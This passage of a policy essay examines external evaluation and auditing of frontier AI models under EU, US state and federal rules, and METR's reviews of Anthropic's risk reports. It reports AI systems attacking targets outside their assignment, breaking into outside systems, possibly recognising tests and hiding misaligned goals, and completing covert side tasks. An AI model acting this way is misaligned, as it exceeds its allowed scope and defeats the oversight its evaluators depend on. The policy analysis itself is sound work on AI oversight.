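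The Code nevertheless has the strongest provisions on access of any existing instrument. Its examples of what evaluators may need include activations, gradients, the chain of thought and the model version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also commit to assess a model's risks before they put it on the EU market, which ties the evaluation to a particular model. They send the European Commission's AI Office a report with any available external findings, or explain why nobody outside the company tested the model.

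The public may see much less than regulators do. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when this is needed to reduce risks. They must keep detailed records for at least ten years, so a regulator could examine an evaluation long after the model's release.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Breaking the Code isn't an offence in itself, but a company that does so must show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

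The Commission's own evaluations matter most for independence, because the developer doesn't choose the evaluator. But the Commission can run them only to check a developer's compliance when documents don't settle the question, or to investigate a systemic risk. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model.

### Disclosure in California and New York, audits in Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both focus on disclosure. Such laws generally require developers to assess their risks and report how they manage them (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

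Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and, when it releases a new frontier model, summarise its risk assessments and state how much outsiders took part in them. A developer can comply by truthfully reporting that no outsider tested the model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires an annual third-party audit.

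The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, imposes framework and audit duties on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 operations. The law takes effect in January 2027, but these duties don't begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

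The audit covers compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, including whether the developer follows its own framework. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

Because the law doesn't set a minimum amount of outside testing, it gives developers a reason to make vague promises. Suppose one developer promises to give outside biologists 20 working days with every new model, but one year gives them 15. Another promises to consult outside experts "where appropriate" and gives them three days. The auditor would have to report a deviation at the first developer, even though it was more careful, and might find nothing wrong at the second.

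A compliance audit can expose problems that a test of the model can't. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. If managers released a model before anyone read the test results, the auditor could find this in the records.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting plants did in Gujarat. But the payment can't depend on the result, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor who can't keep a copy of a log will struggle to show a second team what it contained.

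The law doesn't expressly give auditors a right to interview staff. It protects safety employees who report serious dangers or violations to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list auditors or outside evaluators among the recipients. It would therefore give little protection to an OpenAI engineer who was worried about the three dismissals and spoke candidly with METR.

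Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. This is better than the OpenAI summer pilot, which gave the public only a broad summary.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A first violation costs at most $1 million, or 0.0025% of annual revenue for a company that earns $40 billion. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost at least that much, so a developer could skip its first audit without losing money. Public embarrassment and the higher limit of $3 million for later violations may deter it more. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.2 billion.

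### The White House Accord and government testing

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

The Accord has four layers. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that its controls work, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the external evaluator's task is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

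This is closer to auditing controls than to evaluating a model. The evaluator could confirm that a monitor sends alerts as designed without testing whether the model can help someone make a weapon. The Accord also doesn't require the work to be done before a release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord specifies neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

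The board committee is the most useful part. It must receive the external evaluator's reports and ensure that the company fixes the problems, so managers who want to release a model can't easily hide a finding. But a company could keep its promise even if the evaluator has limited access and publishes nothing.

Government testing before release also depends on the developer's consent. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US institute now called CAISI access to major new models before and after release. The announcement mentioned no minimum testing period and no penalty for releasing a model before testing was finished. The UK institute likewise has no legal power to demand access to a model.

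In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The law firm contrasts this system with the lighter AI Responsibility Accord, which the president described as "self-policing". The two can coexist, because government testers can look for dangerous abilities while a private evaluator examines the company's controls. But the testers themselves cannot stop a release under either arrangement.

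The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an older international pledge, are looser still. In May 2024, 16 companies promised to consider the results of external evaluations where appropriate, which left them to decide when to do so.

### The FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further than any of these US measures. A developer would count as "large" if, over 36 months, it earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, but the auditor would also have a right to access staff and systems.

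A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. California's SB 813 leaves this step voluntary. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safety measures were adequate, including for risks from models used only inside the company, as well as whether the developer followed its own framework.

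At least every six months, the verifier would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer couldn't hold back an unfavourable report. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to report it. This seven-day deadline suits fast-changing models better than a fixed annual cycle.

However, the standard of adequacy is odd, because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing 50,000 deaths, or 500 on average, but should speed up medical research enough to save 5,000 people. It would pass on a simple comparison of averages, although many people would want a say before anyone took that risk. Also, an evaluator who is good at testing biological safeguards has no special skill at forecasting medical benefits.

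The bill doesn't require a verifier's approval before release. A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $10 million per violation per day for defying a suspension order. Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, wants the government to have tools to make companies close safety gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. That would be a sensible addition, because most safety gaps are serious long before anyone can call the risk imminent.

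The bill is unlikely to become law in its present form soon. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees that day and lists no further action as of 9 September. This Congress ends in early January, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced.

Democrats won both chambers in November. Keith expects Frank Pallone to chair the main committee that received the bill (*Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, 2026). But Lau, Frame and colleagues write that it is still unclear what form the new majority's work on AI will take, and that states may move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

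If Congress passes the bill, it would block states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Illinois's audits could then end before producing much evidence about whether mandatory audits work.

### Whether a developer must check the evaluator's word

None of these laws or commitments appears to specify how thoroughly a developer must verify what an evaluator tells it. SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act describe in detail how an auditor checks a developer, but neither describes how a developer should check an evaluator's test environment. A developer could comply with both and still rely on an evaluator's chat message as evidence that the test machines are offline.

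One reason is that these laws apply mostly when a developer releases a model. Under both texts, giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it. So when Anthropic gave models without the public versions' filters to Irregular, neither text would have required it to publish a report on them.

Illinois's duty to report incidents would probably not have applied either. It covers loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and no such harm is known from the Irregular incidents. The FRONTIER Act has no injury condition, so a model that broke into strangers' systems might well count as a reportable loss of control. Developers would then have to report it within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened.

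The Illinois ban on misleading statements comes closest to a duty to check. A developer can't make a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer tells the public that outsiders tested its model in a sealed environment, based only on the evaluator's word. If the environment was not sealed, a court could ask whether relying on the evaluator was reasonable, since a connection test would have taken minutes.

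The FRONTIER Act's ban is weaker because it covers only statements in the release report that the developer knows are inaccurate or misleading. A developer that never ran the connection test could truthfully say it didn't know. Running the test can therefore increase a company's legal risk, because if the test fails, the company knows about the problem and must not conceal it.

The bill has stronger provisions for checking the verifiers. The Commerce Department could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, except that the department wouldn't have to choose cases at random. A verifier that hired a specialist would remain fully responsible for the assessment, much as a nuclear operator remains responsible for its contractors' work. If a licensed verifier had used Irregular's environment, it would have been responsible for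 the open connection.

People harmed in a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This limit may persuade more firms to apply for licences, but it removes one reason for them to be careful.

The EU Code asks developers to consider an evaluator's qualifications and its security and confidentiality protocols. A developer that reviewed those protocols might have missed the fault at Irregular, because an evaluator can protect secret documents well and still leave a test machine connected to the internet.

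### Mandatory or voluntary audits

People who favour mandatory audits argue that companies can narrow or abandon voluntary ones. For example, nobody could hold OpenAI to its promise of employee-like access. A voluntary system also lets the companies that most need checking decline to take part.

A developer that spends 20 working days on outside testing may lose customers to a rival that releases at once. A rule that covers both companies removes that disadvantage. OpenAI has endorsed mandatory third-party audits, though not the whole FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A large company may also like rules that it can afford more easily than its rivals can, but the bill's supporters stress in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill covers only a handful of the biggest developers.

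Opponents of a mandate point out that the methods are immature. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) notes that developers often want different things from outside assessments and that assessors design their studies differently. A law that prescribed one method could force everyone to keep using it after models had learned to game it. An industry submission on the draft EU Code similarly argued that the Code should recognise various approaches, because the draft's demands for time and access went far beyond existing practice.

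Fathom proposes setting one public standard and licensing competing verifiers, who can change their methods as the science improves. The government would revoke the licences of verifiers whose work didn't hold up. This deals fairly well with the problem of outdated methods, but verifiers chosen by developers might compete to be lenient. Disasters would reveal this leniency too slowly. If it raised the chance of a catastrophe at a company from 0.1% to 1% a year, the company would still have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. The government would need to rerun assessments regularly to catch lenient verifiers sooner.

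Supporters of voluntary audits can also cite METR's access at Anthropic, which is deeper than any US law requires and which Anthropic granted about a month after promising it. A law can set a minimum without preventing such agreements, but companies may treat the minimum as sufficient. The Accord's signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn their commitments into law as the technology develops.

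The shortage of evaluators is the most serious practical objection, but it applies much more to model evaluations than to compliance audits. An experienced auditor with some technical help can determine whether a company followed its release procedure, while very few people can test a new model for scheming. Requiring a thorough outside evaluation of every release could therefore lead to many rushed evaluations. The EU Code's exception for developers who can't find an evaluator is a reasonable way to avoid this, provided the AI Office checks how early and how hard they looked.

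## What external reviews have changed in release decisions

Whether outside testing is compulsory or voluntary, a finding can change a release only if someone with the power to postpone the launch hears about it in time. If an evaluator receives a model ten days before launch and finds a serious flaw on the seventh day, the developer has three days to understand the flaw, fix it and have someone check the fix. If that takes longer, the developer must postpone the launch or release a model it knows is flawed.

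The employees who deal with evaluators will probably hear about a flaw first, and they may have to persuade someone more senior to postpone anything. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce adds a second route, through a board committee. Evaluators don't always get to test the fix. METR and Redwood, for instance, had not verified OpenAI's patches when they published the summary of their summer pilot.

### When OpenAI learned of the Astra results

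OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 28 September, UK AISI published results from its tests of a pre-release version in simulated hacking exercises. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, Astra sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its assignment, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

A publication date doesn't show when the developer learned of a result, so the 25-day gap may be less bad than it looks. A government institute can brief a developer weeks before it finishes a public report. OpenAI may well have had at least early results by 3 September, since the institute tested a pre-release version. But testers can also keep working on an old version after the launch, and it isn't clear which happened here.

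If OpenAI had the results before launch, it could have taken them into account, and only its customers lacked them for those 25 days. If the results came later, they could have affected only how widely OpenAI offered the model afterwards. A reasonable developer might have launched in either case if it had good evidence that its filters would stop this behaviour.

Developers could clear up most such cases by including three dates in the system card: when the evaluator sent its first results, when it sent its final ones, and when the developer approved the release. Publishing these dates wouldn't help an attacker.

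Evaluators can finish a risk assessment before a launch. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, before its release that month. This doesn't show whether OpenAI would have delayed the release if METR had objected.

### How often companies respond in public

On 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center of what happens after evaluators report a problem. It identifies 1,120 distinct findings in 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

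The researchers then narrowed these down to 211 adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no publicly documented response from the company that was specific and proportionate.

The study counts a company as having responded to a finding only if the company describes a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributes it to the finding. If an evaluator reports a trick that defeats a filter, a later announcement of "improved filters" doesn't count. The company would have to write that it had blocked the trick because of the evaluator's report.

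The remaining 25 findings are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often companies act. A company may have fixed a flaw without saying so, perhaps to avoid publicizing the attack. The count would be 25 whether companies fixed only those problems or fixed 107 of the 179 but credited evaluators for just 25.

The public record is also incomplete, which could bias the result in either direction. Some developers fix a flaw before the evaluator publishes, and the evaluator may then leave it out of the report. Others have contracts that let them block a damaging finding, so the study would miss problems they never fixed. Even when a response is documented, the fix may not have worked or may have come after the release.

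The study is good evidence that outsiders usually can't tell whether companies ignore evaluators, but only weak evidence that companies do ignore them. A customer who reads about a serious flaw in a model needs to know whether it is still there, and won't know if the company fixes it without saying so.

The Belfer Center also found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and that only one of these cases involved binding action. After comparing AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, the researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, verifying fixes and following up.

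### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The effect of a review is easier to trace when the evaluator lists its objections and the developer later publishes a new version. METR has listed its objections to Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company estimates how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. METR agreed every time that the risk was low, but it often disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning.

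| Review | What METR saw | METR's conclusion | Timing | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, with further evidence in writing and conversation | Risk is low, but some claims may be overconfident | Models already in use | Revised its report during the review |
| March 2026, on sabotage by Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Risk is very low but not negligible, and several supporting claims are weak | Weeks after release | Sent METR a revised version |
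| May 2026, on automated research | The February report's section, with some non-public material | The report doesn't adequately support its conclusion, but later evidence does | Months after release | METR expected it to revise the public report |
| October 2026, on misalignment | The internal August report only | Risk is low, with questions about the method | Nine weeks after the August report | Vetoed and redacted nothing |
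| November 2026, on automated research | The private August report and extensive internal data | Risk was low in July, but models may have crossed a warning threshold | 12 weeks after the August report | Promised its own analysis |

The first review was of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which describes the work as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. METR, the reviewer, thought Opus 4 could be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious, but considered this unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models.

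METR's objections had become more serious by the time it reviewed Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* rates METR's agreement with each of Anthropic's claims. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment, because the model might recognise the tests and outsiders had seen misbehaviour that the assessment missed. METR also thought a small staff survey was poor evidence of the limits of the model's abilities.

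Private correspondence with Anthropic changed some of METR's ratings. METR had objected that Anthropic didn't explain why the new model was more willing to help with safety research, but it dropped the objection once Anthropic told it the cause. Anthropic also disclosed that its experiments on whether the model could secretly complete suspicious side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. The disclosure slightly reduced METR's concern about the ability, but slightly increased its suspicion that other experiments in the report had errors nobody had caught.

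METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR was right to consider this evidence, but Anthropic didn't have it when it decided to release the model. METR's agreement in March therefore doesn't show that the case for release was strong enough in February.

METR raises the same problem more sharply in its May review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. According to the review, Anthropic had based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Even if the 16 were a random sample and all had said no, up to 17% of staff might say yes (95% upper bound). METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. That error hardly affects the statistics, but it suggests nobody had carefully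 checked the main evidence for a claim about catastrophic risk.

METR wrote that, with only the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed in the end because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating research in any key field.

The October review involved much less work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call it "relatively lightweight" and base it solely on the internal report. They began it under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises METR's position as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. Anthropic's feedback led to minor wording changes but did not alter the conclusions. That speaks well of Anthropic on this occasion,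 but if it had vetoed the review, readers might never have known about it.

None of the five reviews came before the public release of the models it mainly concerned. By October, Anthropic had released newer models than those in the August report, including Opus 5.5. But the August report also covered one unreleased internal model, so METR's last two reviews could still inform a decision about that model.

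There are signs that METR's criticism influenced Anthropic's later work. In March, METR's main objection was that the model might have recognised the tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that such recognition may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). But Anthropic may have made these changes on its own after studying newer models. Changes like these, made without explicit credit, would not count as a response under the Belfer study's definition.

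### Whether Anthropic's progress has doubled

METR's most consequential finding concerns the speed of Anthropic's research. If AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared safeguards. Anthropic therefore has a warning threshold for such a speedup, which the post *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".

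In September 2026, Anthropic said it saw no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. The two statements concern different measures, so both can be true.

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It estimated that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

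The estimate depends on the data and method, and other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic had understated its earlier scores, which would make its recent growth look faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 gave a lower figure than METR's, 1.7, because METR also counted unreleased models. People who rely only on public models will therefore see less acceleration.

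METR's figure of 1.9 includes acceleration from every cause, whereas Anthropic's statement was about the part due to AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72. AI alone would therefore have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is below two, as Anthropic said.

The two measures also use different baselines. The threshold is relative to progress before AI assistance, while METR compared recent progress with an earlier period that ended in October 2025, when Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI. If AI had already made research 20% faster during that period, the same calculation gives an AI speedup of about 2.1 over the original rate, just above the threshold. Nobody knows the actual percentage, so METR's figures are compatible with a speedup above or below the threshold.

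The word "sustained" is another difference, since a company can double its pace for a month without keeping it up. METR's data also ran into October, after Anthropic's statement. Both statements could therefore have been true when they were made.

The conflict over what Anthropic told the public in August is clearer. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the risk report described AI as speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

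The public wording was defensible as a best guess, but it left out how close the guess was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. According to Scripps News, METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration. An outsider with only the public version could not have discovered this.

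Readers still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it describes the redactions that mattered for those conclusions.

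Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his reply, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speedup could help other companies go faster and so increase the risk. This is a reasonable concern about training methods, but it would be a poor reason to withhold Anthropic's estimate of how close it is to its threshold, because that estimate would give competitors little technical help.

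McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised new safety and security measures and a report on where Anthropic stands relative to its policy. He did not announce a delay to any model.

### What to do when an evaluator objects

Most outside findings are currently advice, which a developer can accept, reject or ignore. Evaluators can give advice quickly, and they can raise a vague worry without having to prove it. But a developer can reject good advice, and the Belfer study shows that outsiders can rarely tell when this happens.

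An evaluator can publish its dissent, as METR did in May and November. Customers and regulators can then decide for themselves, and the developer has to consider how it will look if the evaluator turns out to be right. For this to affect a release, the evaluator must be free to publish before the launch and to explain its reasons. If the evidence is redacted, readers know that the evaluator disagrees but have little idea what to worry about.

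Developers would find it harder to ignore a finding if they had to answer it in writing. Before launch, they would have to say whether they accept each serious finding, what they changed, and who confirmed the fix. If they changed nothing, they would have to explain why they are releasing the model anyway. OpenAI did something similar after the methodology review of gpt-oss. The 179 significant findings in the Belfer study span three and a half years, about one a week across the whole industry, so answering them would not be a heavy burden.

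Companies could fill these answers with empty phrases. To make that harder, a named executive could sign each answer, and the evaluator could publicly state whether the answer addresses the finding. Details of a working attack could stay private until the developer has fixed the flaw.

A veto would give the evaluator the most power, but evaluators make mistakes. If the earlier hypothetical evaluator with a 60% detection rate had a veto, it would block 120 of the 200 flawed models, but also 40 of the 800 sound ones. If five such evaluators each had a veto and raised false alarms independently, a sound model would have a 23% chance of being blocked.

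METR's May review is also evidence against giving evaluators a veto. An evaluator with the power to block any release whose risk report was inadequate could have stopped Opus 4.6, a model that METR later judged to pose very little risk of this kind. But nobody could be sure of that beforehand, and a release that turns out well may still have been too risky given what was known at the time.

There are other good reasons to leave the decision with the developer. It knows more about the model than any outsider, and it has to weigh all the risks together, while a biology specialist may know nothing about how well the company contains its agents. Delay can also increase risk, for instance if the new model would replace one with weaker safeguards. And a developer that makes the decision can't blame an evaluator for approving a dangerous model. For much the same reason, nuclear operators remain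 responsible for the parts they install.

A veto would also give a company with billions of dollars at stake in a launch much more reason to pressure evaluators than if they could only criticise the launch. Small nonprofits that depend on the company for access would find that pressure hard to resist.

The main argument for letting someone outside the company stop a dangerous release is that the developer collects the revenue while other people bear much of the harm if it goes wrong. This argument is strong, but a public authority is better suited to the job than an evaluator the company chose, because the authority can hear from several evaluators and the company can challenge its decision in court.

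For disagreements that don't justify a government order, the best of these options seems to be requiring the developer to answer in writing and allowing the evaluator to publish its dissent. The answer has to come before the launch, because a developer that can reply afterwards has little reason to hurry. If an evaluator reports a serious flaw three days before the planned launch and the developer needs a week to investigate, the launch would wait until the developer had answered. The developer would still make the final decision.
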